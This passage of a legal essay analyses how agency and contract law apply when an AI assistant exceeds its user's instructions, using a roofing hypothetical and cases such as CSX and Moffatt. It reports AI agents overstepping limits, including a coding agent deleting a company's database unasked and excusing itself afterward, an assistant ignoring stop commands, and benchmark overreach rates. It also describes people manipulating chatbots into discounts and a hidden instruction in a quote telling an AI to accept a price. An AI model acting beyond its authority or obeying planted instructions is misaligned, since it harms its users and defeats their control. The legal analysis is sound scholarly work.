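The majority repeatedly limited its reasoning to *deterministic* programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Most assistants run on language models, which usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different bargains. The majority looked to Boonen because he had chosen the price of 10 bitcoins and could explain why, but no engineer chose $9,400 for Ana's roof. A provider could make the software's prices more repeatable by turning off much of the randomness, but there would still be no human decision that explains them.

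This gap matters little in the roof example. A claim of mistake depends on what the other party knew, and Ben is a human who can testify about that. Ana knows what limit she set. The majority's comparison with an outsider's falsehood also fits the facts fairly well, with the provider in Quoine's position and Ben in B2C2's. Ana might answer that B2C2's and the traders' programs had worked as designed, whereas her assistant had not followed her instructions, so her mistake did concern the price. She would still have to prove that Ben knew or should have known about it.

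The difficulty would be serious if Ben also used an assistant. Its developers trained the model for millions of users and knew nothing about this roof, so a court that asked only what they knew would almost never find knowledge of a mistake, even at $94,000. The court could instead ask what Ben knew while the assistant ran, but he might not have read any of the messages. Whether the law should treat him as knowing what his software processed is a separate problem. Mance's test avoids much of that problem, because a court can ask what a reasonable roofer would have thought of the deal without examining anyone's code.

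### Does attribution stop at $8,000?

Ana's best argument is that UETA attributes only her own acts to her, and that she told the assistant not to do this. Two of the examples under section 9 support her, because in one the employee has authority and in the other the computer orders goods within particular parameters. The comment on tools also rests on the assumption that a program can operate only within its preset programming. And if the necessary intention comes from how Ana used the machine, as the comment on section 14 suggests, she used it with a limit of $8,000.

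Ben can reply that a tool's owner is responsible for its results, including bad ones. According to the National Conference's introduction to UETA, the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. He can also distinguish the stock-ordering computer's parameters, which it cannot exceed, from Ana's typed instruction, which her assistant could fail to follow. A spending cap in her payment service would have been much more like a parameter, and Ana was the one who could have set it. Ben could not even see her instruction.

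Ana can respond that the same introduction also leaves the question of whose message it is to "law outside this Act". The drafters evidently expected existing law to answer that question easily, as it does when a computer orders more stock at a set price. UETA therefore does not settle the dispute by itself.

The better reading is probably that attribution covers the whole message, including the price. It would be strange to attribute an email agreeing to $9,400 to Ana only up to her $8,000 limit. That limit could still matter later, when the court decides what the message commits her to. Contract law usually judges a promise by how it reasonably appears to the person who receives it. In version A, Ben receives an acceptance in Ana's name from her account, so she would probably owe the full price unless she had another defense, such as one based on how the assistant used the false rival bid.

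Version B is harder because Ben knows that an AI is acting for Ana, and a court might ask whether he should have wondered what she had allowed it to do. This closely resembles a question about a human agent's authority. UETA does not rule out that question, and the guide to the Model Law states that article 7 is not meant to displace agency law.

The same issue arises when the user is a business, as with the landlord whose AI gave Laura Mack more time to pay her rent. If users answer for everything their software writes, the emails were the landlord's, even though the leasing office called the extension a mistake. Mack would still have to show that the emails legally changed what she owed or when it was due. A narrow reading would protect Ana, but it would also let a business disown its software's promises by pointing to instructions its customers had never seen.

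The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants in consumer contracts in 2025. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are now drafting terms for businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), which the Institute has not yet approved.

Such terms could work well between companies that trade regularly, since the parties can agree to depart from both articles 7 and 8 of the Model Law. Ben and Ana are dealing with each other for the first time, but he could still protect them both by asking her to confirm the price herself before he orders any shingles.

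## Actual authority: what an instruction permits

If Ben never asks Ana to confirm the price, a court that borrows from agency law would start with what she told her assistant. Actual authority depends on the dealings between principal and agent, so what Ben knew and whose name was on the emails don't matter. If the assistant had actual authority to agree to $9,400, Ana would normally owe that sum in all four versions of the story. Otherwise, Ben would have to rely on another rule, such as apparent authority.

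### Express and implied authority

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes at the time, based on the principal's words or conduct, that the principal wants it done. Authority is *express* if the principal spells out the act and *implied* if the agent reasonably infers it. Section 2.02 extends authority to acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives.

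The agent's understanding counts for more than the principal's private wishes, because even detailed instructions leave the agent to decide what to do when it is time to act. But according to a comment that Desai and Riedl quote, the agent has authority for an act only if the agent reasonably believes the instructions cover it.

Desai and Riedl illustrate implied authority with an urgent delivery. At 3 p.m. a boss tells an employee to get a document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the employee can ask anything. FedEx charges $150, UPS $100 and the Postal Service $75. The employee chooses FedEx. They conclude that the employee probably had authority to do so, since the boss stressed the urgency and set no budget, and FedEx is a common choice. If the employee paid out of pocket, the boss would have to reimburse them. The choice only has to be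 reasonable, even if a cheaper service might have done just as well.

A budget changes the result. In an earlier version of the example, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) has the boss set a $100 limit. The employee could still reasonably pick UPS at $95 over the Postal Service at $75, but one who spent $150 might have to cover the extra $50.

Courts have applied the rule on incidental acts to much larger tasks. In *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio, Inc.* (1999), migrant workers sued a chicken processor in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas. A temporary agency, America's Tempcorp, had recruited workers in Texas for the company's plant in Winesburg, Ohio. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Revolt over conditions at poultry plants*, the company denied responsibility for the workers' housing and for promises its recruiter had allegedly made. The court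 found that authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote plant included authority to deal with their housing and transportation. It wrote, in a passage Desai and Riedl quote, that express authority carries implied authority to do "all things proper, usual, and necessary" to exercise it.

In a later case about farm workers, however, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit held that Bland Farms was not liable under agency law for fees that third parties had charged people seeking work there. A connection with recruitment is therefore not enough by itself to make an employer liable for such fees.

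On the same reasoning, a person Ana asked to find a roofer could send Ben photographs of the roof and arrange an inspection. Paying a modest deposit would probably be incidental too, if roofers in the area usually ask for one. It is less clear that "find" includes "hire". Ana might have wanted only a name and a quote, although giving the assistant a budget and a payment card suggests she wanted the job booked.

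### What could replace the agent's belief

An assistant may not have beliefs in the sense the Restatement requires, and a court is unlikely to want to decide whether it does. The court could use at least three substitutes for those beliefs: what a reasonable human in the assistant's place would have understood, what the user meant, and what the system was technically permitted to do.

The reasonable-human test keeps half of the existing rule and is the easiest to apply. Nobody told to stay under $8,000 could reasonably think $9,400 was acceptable, so the assistant had no actual authority to agree to it or to pay the deposit toward that contract.

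This test leaves out the other half of the rule, the agent's actual belief, which matters when an agent knows more than an outsider would. Suppose Ana had told a human helper the week before that she would pay no more than $7,000 unless the roofer offered a warranty. The helper could not ignore this just because a stranger would read her latest message differently. A court could get a similar result with software by assuming the imaginary human had the information the assistant had when it acted, including earlier conversations and saved notes. The provider's logs might be better evidence than a human agent's memory.

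Unusual circumstances make the test harder to apply. Riedl and Desai give the example of an AI shopper that buys eggs just after an outbreak of bird flu. "At the best cost" is a sensible unstated instruction in normal times, but during a shortage the shopper has to weigh a high price against not getting a staple food. They compare implied authority to the familiar computer science problem that nobody can write out everything a system should and should not do. A reasonable human often solves this problem by asking, and an assistant can send a question in seconds.

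Using Ana's actual meaning would be simpler in principle. She meant $8,000, so $9,400 was unauthorized. But if she had privately been willing to pay $9,500, the assistant would have had authority to do what she had told it not to do. This test also relies heavily on testimony Ana would give after the dispute began. She could say that $9,400 had been fine all along if roofing prices had risen since the deal, or that she had meant the $8,000 limit if they had fallen.

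AI researchers separate instructions from wishes too. *OverAct* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use personal data, counts a tool as excessive if the user's literal words did not require it. *OverAct* does not claim that users would always object to the excess. Someone who asks for a bank balance might also be glad to hear about a suspicious charge. A literal test makes measurement easy, but it would be too narrow as a legal test because it would leave almost no room for implied authority.

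A court could instead look at technical permission. The assistant was able to send the acceptance from Ana's email account and pay the deposit with her card, so under this test it was authorized to do both. The test offers certainty because permissions are recorded and do not depend on anyone's state of mind. But people routinely give software more access than a task needs.

### The PocketOS deletion

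An AI agent's permissions can let it do far more than it has authority to do, as an incident dated 24 April 2026 shows (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*). PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, was using Cursor, a coding assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that Cursor ran into a mismatched credential during a routine task and tried to fix the problem by deleting the company's database, without asking anyone. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and rental businesses temporarily lost access to bookings and customer records.

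The assistant made the deletion using an access token (a string of characters that works like a password) that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, wrote that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains and had no idea that it could do anything else. In fact, it gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its cloud provider. In Railway's report of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the request was authenticated and that the system carried it out as it would have for any other program. Railway recovered the data and applied its dashboard's existing 48-hour delay to such deletions.

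Technical permission to do something is not actual authority to do it. The AI agent had technical permission to destroy PocketOS's database, but the company plainly did not want this, and a human engineer with the same routine task could not reasonably have thought that it did.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the assistant's reply included "you never asked me to delete anything". This would be strong evidence that a human agent knew it lacked authority, but it is much weaker evidence for a language model, because the model wrote the explanation after the deletion and may not have described what caused it. Records of the instruction and the steps that followed are more reliable.

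The reasonable-human test therefore seems the best of the three, and it is the closest to existing law. Permissions and the user's later testimony would serve as evidence in applying it.

### Changing Ana's instruction

The three tests give different answers as the wording changes. In each row of the table, the assistant agrees to pay Ben $9,400.

| What Ana provides | Reasonable human's understanding | Ana's actual meaning | Technical permission |
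|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay under $8,000" | Not authorized | Not authorized, unless she would privately have paid more | Authorized |
| "Around $8,000" | Probably not authorized without asking | Depends on how much leeway she had in mind | Authorized |
| "Get it fixed before the rain" | Authorized if the price is ordinary and time is short | Depends on whether she had an unstated budget | Authorized |
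| No limit, but a card with a $10,000 ceiling | Authorized if the price is ordinary | Depends on whether she had an unstated budget | Authorized |

The last column never changes. Ana could write almost anything without affecting the result, which is a good reason to doubt the test.

"Around $8,000" gives the assistant some leeway, and few people would complain about $8,300. At $9,400, a careful human would probably call her first, unless the quotes showed that nobody would do the work for less.

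Like the courier instruction, "Get it fixed before the rain" sets a deadline but no price. If a storm is due tomorrow and $9,400 is a normal price for the roof, Ana has probably authorized that price even if she had hoped to pay $6,000. She would not have authorized $30,000. The courier example also depends on the boss being busy on the phone. If Ana normally answers within minutes and the storm is a week away, accepting an expensive offer without messaging her first is harder to justify.

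A card's spending limit is not the same as its holder's budget. In Desai and Riedl's example, an absent-minded historian's assistant tries to buy a rare book for $24 million, and her card company declines the charge. The limit prevents a disaster, but it does not mean she wanted to spend everything below it. A bank may have set Ana's $10,000 limit years ago based on her income. The limit also restricts only payments, so the assistant could promise Ben $94,000 by email and pay the $2,000 deposit without exceeding it.

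Assistants may make this mistake themselves. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a test of AI buyers and sellers, reports that buyers with larger budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget, instead of bargaining further. Their average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between the best and worst budget settings. The researchers warn that real assistants might take their budgets from account balances or spending limits. Ana's assistant could then overpay by thousands of dollars while staying within its budget. A price far above the ordinary one would be unauthorized under the reasonable-human test, but a merely disappointing price probably would not be.

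### Settings and approval prompts

Permission settings can still be good evidence of what a user wants. If Ana sets a hard cap of $8,000 for the roof, she has communicated a limit as clearly as if she had typed it in her instruction. The absence of a cap proves much less, particularly if she never saw the setting, because a default chosen by the provider is weak evidence of her wishes.

A setting that lets an assistant spend money without asking also needs careful reading. Ana may switch off the prompts because she is tired of confirming every grocery order. This changes how the assistant carries out her tasks, but it does not add buying a roof to them. Yan (2026) makes the same distinction in an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, separating whether a task calls for an action from whether the user wants to approve that action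 first.

In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group approved or denied every action. In the second, a model decided which actions to refer to the user. The third group set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

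People who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. For example, 19 of the 31 people asked about a $25 airport lounge pass approved it, although the task didn't require one. They were not spending their own money. The comparison was also not fully random, because Yan assigned some later recruits directly to the rule-writing group.

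These approvals would usually count as express authority. If Ana's assistant asks, "Accept Ben's offer of $9,400?" and she taps yes while crossing the street, the assistant can reasonably take that as permission to exceed her limit for this deal. But if the prompt omits the price and asks only "Continue booking the roofer?", a human agent who had just gone $1,400 over budget could not reasonably treat her yes as permission to do so.

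OpenAI designed Operator, an earlier assistant, to ask before taking a significant or irreversible step, but Desai and Riedl recount that it bought a *Washington Post* reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees, without asking. If a provider tells users that its product will ask before buying, a fair reading of their instructions should take that into account. With such a product, "find a roofer" looks more like "bring me an offer" than "hire one".

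Yan also tested software that enforces users' rules by sorting tools into categories. With a simulated "never" rule, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the blocked category. An assistant might therefore be able to do something that its user has expressly forbidden, but it would still have no actual authority to do it.

### Stopping a task, and instructions that have gone stale

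A principal can withdraw authority at any time, even if she promised not to. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, the withdrawal takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

Suppose Ben has offered to do the job for $7,900, within Ana's limit. At 2:00 she types, "Stop, my brother will do it." The assistant is in the middle of a step and has not yet processed her message, so it accepts the offer at 2:01. If it had accepted at 1:59, Ana would be bound and could not undo the contract by telling the assistant to stop.

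It is probably best to treat the assistant's authority as having ended when her message reached the system that takes her instructions. A human agent can have notice of a message without having read it. If the assistant had to process the message first, one that checked for new instructions only once an hour would keep its authority longer than one that checked constantly. Ben cannot see when the message arrived or was processed, but the rules that protect him are part of apparent authority.

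An AI agent may keep acting after its user withdraws its authority. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source assistant to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to. Desai and Riedl identify the software as OpenClaw, which can run commands directly on a user's computer. She had withdrawn whatever authority it had, but she still needed a way to shut it down. Disconnecting the email account or the card would be safer for Ana than sending another message, and a court would probably treat either step as at least a partial withdrawal of authority.

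Under section 3.09, authority also ends, even if nobody withdraws it, when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer consent. Suppose Ana writes in March, "Book a good roofer under $8,000 whenever one is free." In June she sells the house, and the sale documents arrive in the inbox that the assistant reads. In July the assistant books Ben for $7,500. A human with the same access to her mail should have realized that she no longer needed a roofer, so the assistant had no actual authority to book him.

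If Ana had changed her mind and told no one, the March instruction would still apply. The technical permission would last until somebody removed it or it expired. Expiry dates, like those that Meta's Muse puts on permissions, reduce the danger, but whoever sets the date has to guess how long the instruction will be useful.

### How often assistants go beyond their instructions

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four coding products took actions the user had not authorized. The tests covered about 7,500 runs across 500 harmless tasks, each of which the software could complete without exceeding its authority. In one task, a user asks the software to tidy a messy folder, and the danger is that it also deletes the only copy of some important passwords. The software took at least one unauthorized action in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product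 and the model, with an average of 10.8%.

The design of the product mattered more than the model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 went too far in 27.7% of runs in one product and 1.1% in another, whose policy was to ask before continuing. These rates may slightly overstate the problem, because when a person rechecked a sample of 50 runs, about a quarter of those flagged by the automatic scoring were acceptable. The tests also ran with the products' permission gates disabled.

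Qu and colleagues also tested whether stating the limits helped. In one comparison on 76 tasks, the rate was zero when the prompt set out what the user had consented to, and 17.1% when the researchers removed that passage. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a broader test that also varied other features of the tasks. Ana was probably wise to write down her limit, but doing so didn't guarantee that the agent would follow it.

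Numerical limits are closest to her case. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tests whether eight models would respect a position limit, a cap on how much a trader may hold. In one setting, the violation rate was 2% for GPT-5.4 and 92% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. In another, no model broke the limit.

Pressure to finish a task seems to make models more likely to exceed their authority. *ScopeBench* (2026) uses 30 computer-security tasks that were impossible to complete without crossing a boundary the user had set. Models crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, which the paper treats as an upper bound for tasks that also have a permitted solution. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) covers that more ordinary situation, with 25,207 runs of 13 models in which the unauthorized step was useful but unnecessary. It also tests whether models keep acting on an instruction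 after the period in which the user wanted them to.

None of these studies involved an assistant hiring a roofer, and companies have since released newer models, but the results show that Ana's problem is plausible. They don't expand her assistant's authority, because someone who hires a clerk with a reputation for overspending has not agreed to the overspending.

Ana's reaction to earlier overruns could matter more. Suppose the assistant had gone 15% over budget on a plumber in May and an electrician in June, and Ana had seen both bills and paid them without complaint. A human helper might reasonably conclude that her limits were flexible. If the assistant's records included both jobs, Ben would have a much better argument that $9,400 was within its actual authority.

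## Acts beyond the user's instructions: apparent authority, estoppel and ratification

On the original facts, Ana has no history of paying for overruns, and her assistant had no actual authority to agree to $9,400. Ben can still try to hold her responsible under three other doctrines. Apparent authority depends on what she led him to believe before the deal, estoppel on her carelessness or her failure to correct his mistake, and ratification on what she did after she learned of the deal.

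### What Ben has to show

Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that apparent authority depends on what the third party reasonably believes, so Ben's belief now matters rather than the assistant's. Ana told only her assistant about the $8,000 limit, so it does not affect what Ben could reasonably believe.

The definition in section 2.03, which appears in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), has four elements:

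1. The principal made a *manifestation*, meaning words or conduct that convey to others that someone has authority to act for her.
2. The third party believed that this person had authority.
3. The belief was reasonable.
4. The belief is traceable to the manifestation.

Section 2.03 applies to "an agent or other actor", so Ben would not need to prove that the assistant had consented to anything or owed Ana any duty. Kleinberger (2011) likewise states in a textbook that agency law covers a party who merely appears to have authority. Whether "other actor" includes software is less clear, since the drafters were probably thinking of people such as impostors and former employees.

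Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. Under section 3.11, it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. If Ana tells her assistant at 2:00 to stop and it accepts Ben's $7,900 offer at 2:01, Ben may still be able to hold her to the deal.

### Companies that let someone act for them

A principal can create apparent authority without saying anything. In the English case *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director who managed a company's property hired architects to plan a development. The project collapsed, and the company refused to pay the architects because it had never appointed him managing director. The Court of Appeal held that the company owed the fees. Its board had known that he was acting as managing director and had let him continue.

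Lord Justice Diplock explained that someone with actual authority to manage the company must have represented that the agent could make this kind of contract, and that the third party must have relied on the representation. The board had made that representation by its conduct. He also required that the company's constitution permit the contract and the delegation, a condition that does not apply to an individual like Ana.

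In *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead* (1968), the chairman of Brayhead promised, without his board's approval, to cover an investor's losses. The trial judge held Brayhead to the promise because the chairman had apparent authority. The Court of Appeal agreed that Brayhead was bound, but Lord Denning thought the chairman also had actual authority. For months the board had let him commit the company to contracts and report them afterwards, which implied that he had permission.

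Denning gave an example that resembles Ana's case. A board tells its managing director not to order goods worth more than £500 without approval, and he orders £1,000 worth. The company has to pay a supplier who did not know about the limit, because outsiders may assume that a managing director has the powers that usually go with the job.

Ben didn't know about the limit either, but his case is harder because nobody yet knows what powers a personal AI assistant usually has. His position would improve if it became standard for assistants to ask their users before doing anything consequential, as Meta says Muse does, because a roofer who received an acceptance from one could then reasonably assume that the customer had approved it.

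### When only the agent vouches for the authority

In *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Recovery Express, Inc.* (2006), a federal court in Massachusetts considered whether a company email address is enough to create apparent authority. In August 2003, CSX, which sold old railcars, received a badly written email from Albert Arillotta, who said he was from "interstate demolition and recovery express" and wanted to buy railcars for scrap. His email address ended in recoveryexpress.com.

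Recovery Express said that Arillotta had never worked there. He was a partner in Interstate Demolition, a young company that shared Recovery's offices, telephones and, apparently, email service. He took the railcars, his check bounced, and CSX sued Recovery for $115,757.36.

Judge William Young ruled for Recovery without a trial. Arillotta had given CSX a street address and phone numbers that the two companies shared, and had said on the phone that he was acting for Recovery, but none of this counted because it came from him. Recovery's only relevant act before the sale was giving him an email address. Young held that CSX could not reasonably rely on that alone, since otherwise any employee with a company address, "down to the night watchman", could make the same contracts as the president. He cited decisions reaching the same conclusion about business cards, company vehicles and office stationery.

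A Texas appeals court reached the opposite result in *PanAmerican Operating v. Maud Smith Estate* (2013). An independent contractor had used a petroleum company's email account to negotiate an oil and gas lease, and the company refused to pay after the price of oil fell. According to Internet Cases' *Independent contractor's email was key factor in finding he had apparent authority*, the court distinguished *CSX* because the petroleum company knew about the negotiations and did nothing to disclaim the contractor's authority.

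Both decisions weaken Ben's case. In version B, the assistant says that it is Ana's AI assistant, but that statement cannot establish its authority. Unlike the petroleum company, Ana did not know that a negotiation over $9,400 was under way. Ben needs to point to something Ana did herself, most obviously giving the assistant her email account and payment card.

### Is handing over an account enough?

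Courts have mostly considered this question in cases where someone misused an account. Skilbeck's *Williams Group Australia v Crocker and the (Non)Binding Nature of Electronic Signatures* discusses a supplier that sold building materials on credit to a company with three directors. The supplier had received a guarantee with all three directors' electronic signatures, which appeared to make each of them personally liable. The company ran up more than A$880,000 in debt. But an unknown person had added the signature of one director, Crocker, without his knowledge, through HelloFax, an online signing service. Crocker had never changed the password that came with his account.

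The New South Wales Court of Appeal held in 2016 that Crocker did not have to pay, and that he had not represented anything to the supplier by leaving his password unchanged. Skilbeck criticizes this result, pointing out that the supplier had accepted a similar guarantee by the same electronic means in 2010 and had little reason for suspicion. Skilbeck argues that an omission can be just as misleading as a statement when people deal with each other online.

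The supplier also relied on cases in which a company had represented, by the way it organized its business, that its staff had authority. Allens' *E-signature a case study but not a test case* (2016) reports that the trial court thought these cases irrelevant to an individual like Crocker. The appeal court suggested, however, that the outcome might have been different if the supplier had been suing the company, which had set up the HelloFax system. Ana is an individual like Crocker, but she connected the assistant to her accounts herself.

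In *Urteil vom 11.05.2011* (2011), a case before the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, a woman's fiancé had used her eBay account without permission while she was away to offer the furnishings of a bar for sale. A man bid up to €1,000, and the listing came down the next day. The bidder valued the goods at €33,820 and sued the woman for the difference of €32,820.

The court dismissed his claim. She had not authorized the sale, approved it later or knowingly let her fiancé use the account. German law can also bind someone who should have noticed and prevented such conduct, but normally only if it lasted for some time or happened repeatedly, and this was the first time. Failing to protect her password adequately was not enough to bind her. eBay's terms made members responsible for everything that happened through their accounts, but the court held that this clause did not make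 her liable to other users.

An appeal court in Cologne had taken a similar view of email. According to OLG Köln's *Interrogatories upon the conclusion of a contract in the internet auction* (2002), having an email account, like having a credit card, does not by itself make the holder bear the risk of fraud.

Ana's conduct goes further than any of this, because she deliberately gave her assistant access for this job. The night watchman problem is also less serious with a personal account. A company gives email addresses to employees of every rank, but software that can write from Ana's own address can do so because she gave it access, unless someone hijacked her account.

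Her card is useful evidence too, though it shows that she trusted the assistant to pay for things, not that it could agree to any price. The deposit could have contributed to Ben's belief only if he received it before he agreed to the job, although a later payment might have reassured him before he bought materials. A phone number is probably the weakest evidence of the three, because callers can fake the number he sees.

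Access to the account, together with an advance deposit, is probably enough for an ordinary roofing contract. A court that followed *CSX* closely could disagree, because Ana never communicated with Ben herself.

Businesses often give the other side more to rely on. Laura Mack's landlord had told residents that an AI system could handle questions about rent, which is a direct statement from the principal to the third party. But it is debatable whether authority to "handle questions" includes authority to give a tenant more time to pay.

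### When Ben should ask

A third party cannot rely on apparent authority if something about the deal should have made them check. The judge in *CSX* thought an unsolicited, poorly written email from a stranger was suspicious enough to require checking, given that more than $115,000 of goods was at stake. CSX could have protected itself by requiring a purchase order from one of the companies. English courts also expect an outsider to ask questions when a transaction is odd in itself, such as when a director pays checks made out to his company into his own bank account.

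A price of $9,400 is not odd if roofs like Ana's usually cost about that much. Ben should ask questions if the assistant agrees to $94,000, offers to pay the whole price in advance, or asks him to forward part of the deposit to someone else. He should also ask questions if it accepts $9,400 a few messages after mentioning an $8,000 budget. In version B, he knows that he is dealing with software that can make mistakes, so a court might expect a little more caution from him than if Ana had sent her brother.

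Ben also needs to ask the right person. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), shipowners knew that a manager had no general authority to make a three-year charter, but they relied on his false assurance that his superiors had approved it. The House of Lords held that the company was not bound, because an agent cannot create authority by claiming to have it. If Ben emails Ana to ask whether she has approved the price, the assistant may answer. Phoning her would be better, unless the assistant also answers her calls.

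### Must Ben see two parties?

Software cannot be a legal agent, but in the article that Mik reviews, DeMott suggests that apparent agency and apparent authority could still provide "anchor points for liability" when someone presents a "non-person tool" to others as able to act. This would protect Ben, who cannot see the assistant's instructions or tell whether it is working properly.

Mik objects that apparent authority requires a third party who perceives two entities, a principal and an agent. She doubts that she would distinguish a shopping bot on Amazon's website from Amazon itself. She thinks the doctrine would be even harder to apply if the software worked invisibly in the background, or if two AI agents dealt with each other.

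Her objection succeeds in version A because Ben thinks Ana herself is writing, so he has no belief about whether anyone else has authority to act for her. This probably doesn't hurt him, because ordinary contract law would probably hold her to an acceptance sent in her name from her own account.

The German court offers another solution to Mik's problem. The bidder on eBay also thought he was dealing with the account holder herself, and the court applied the rules of agency by analogy. Under that approach, the outcome in version A would depend on what Ana had authorized or knowingly allowed. Ben might do worse than under the ordinary contract rule, though Ana, unlike the woman in the eBay case, knew that something else was using her account.

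The objection is much weaker in version B, where the messages distinguish Ana from her assistant. In Mik's example, a customer visits a company's website, whereas Ana's assistant approaches a stranger and says whom it works for. Ben can believe that Ana has given the software power to make a deal without believing that the software is a person.

Apparent authority still seems useful in version B, although Mik also criticizes it as unnecessary if the user of a tool is liable anyway. Attributing the assistant's messages to Ana does not settle whether Ben should have wondered about the limits of the assistant's authority. A court can use apparent authority to decide this, because it protects a reasonable belief that the assistant could agree to a $9,400 deal but not an unreasonable belief that it could agree to a $94,000 one.

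Ben may therefore have an easier claim when Ana's assistant hides that it is software than when it discloses this. The difference is defensible because Ben can call Ana if he knows he is dealing with software, but has no reason to if he thinks he is already writing to her.

If Ben also used an assistant and read none of the messages himself, a court could borrow Mance's test from *Quoine* and ask what a reasonable roofer would have believed.

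### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Mik finds indirect support for her objection in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where the tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. In November 2022, after the death of a grandmother, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about flights from Vancouver to Toronto. It replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite.

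Moffatt claimed C$880 after Air Canada refused a partial refund. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* reports that the tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal based its decision on the tort of negligent misrepresentation, not on contract or agency. It held that Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and had breached that duty. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another, and would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

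The tribunal therefore did not decide whether a chatbot can have apparent authority, or whether a company must honor a price that its chatbot promises. Air Canada also gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) suggests that the airline might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. The article also cites a report in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine that the chatbot was not built with AI. If that is correct, the decision is about conventional software.

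An older American case that Sookman cites is closer to Ana's situation because it involved a contract. In 1972, the federal Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held State Farm to its computer's renewal of an insurance policy. The court reasoned that a computer acts only on the information and directions its human programmers supply. That reasoning fits State Farm's computer better than an assistant that exceeds a limit its user has set.

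### Third parties who manipulate the assistant

Some assistants are easy to talk into bad deals. When Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its office in 2025, people persuaded it to sell items at a loss, as Desai and Riedl mention.

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a more expensive case, based on a February 2026 Reddit post seeking legal advice. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British business's chatbot to create a discount and then to keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code, and the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The shop's system did not accept the code, so the customer paid a deposit and put the code in the order comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

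Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should generally make businesses honor what their chatbots promise, because businesses choose the software and can supervise it, while customers can't tell which promises it is authorized to make. This argument is strong for a customer who asks a normal question and gets a plausible answer, but weak for someone who spends an hour getting a chatbot to offer an 80% discount, since that person has every reason to suspect that the business would not agree.

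The same test can separate hard bargaining from manipulation in Ben's case. If he persuades the assistant that $9,400 is fair because the roof is steep and shingles now cost more, he has only negotiated well, and a human helper might have accepted the same argument. If the assistant tells him that Ana's limit is $8,000 and he repeats his price until it gives in, he knows it is exceeding its authority, so he cannot claim that its use of her email account led him to reasonably believe otherwise.

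Suppose instead that Ben hides a line in his written quote telling any AI that reads it to accept the price. His own trick would have caused the acceptance, and Ana could also argue that he obtained the contract by fraud.

The case is harder if Ben tells no lies and knows of no limit, but sends the same offer 200 times overnight because he has heard that repetition can get AI assistants to accept. The outcome should probably depend on what he understood about Ana's wishes. A human would have stopped replying, and a roofer who uses a tactic that works only on software probably suspects that she would have refused.

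### Estoppel

Estoppel can make Ana liable even if she did nothing that counts as a manifestation. Under section 2.05, Ben would have to show that he justifiably changed his position, to his detriment, because he believed the deal was on her account. He would also have to show either that Ana intentionally or carelessly caused his belief, or that she knew of it, knew that it might lead him to act, and did not take reasonable steps to tell him the truth.

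Estoppel is narrower than apparent authority because it requires Ben to have changed his position. If Ana cancels an hour after the deal, before he has spent money or turned down other work, he has no claim under section 2.05, but he may have one if he has already bought materials for her roof.

Whether Ana was careless is debatable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a deployer "knows or ought to know" about this kind of harm because incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions have been published. Their argument mainly concerns company directors and public officials, who have lawyers and technical staff. Ana bought a consumer product and wrote down a sensible limit. She would look more careless if she had switched off the approval prompts after the assistant overspent on a plumber.

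Estoppel failed in Crocker's case because he had made no representation to the supplier. Section 2.05 favors third parties more because it covers people who have made no manifestation, but a court might still hesitate to treat every user of a popular product as careless.

Ben's claim is much stronger if Ana learns of the booking and says nothing. Suppose she reads on Tuesday that her assistant has booked him for $9,400, and he orders the shingles on Wednesday. She could have prevented the loss with a one-line message. Open Casebook's *Estoppel* gives the same rule for a principal who knows of the third party's mistake and does not correct it.

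### Ratification

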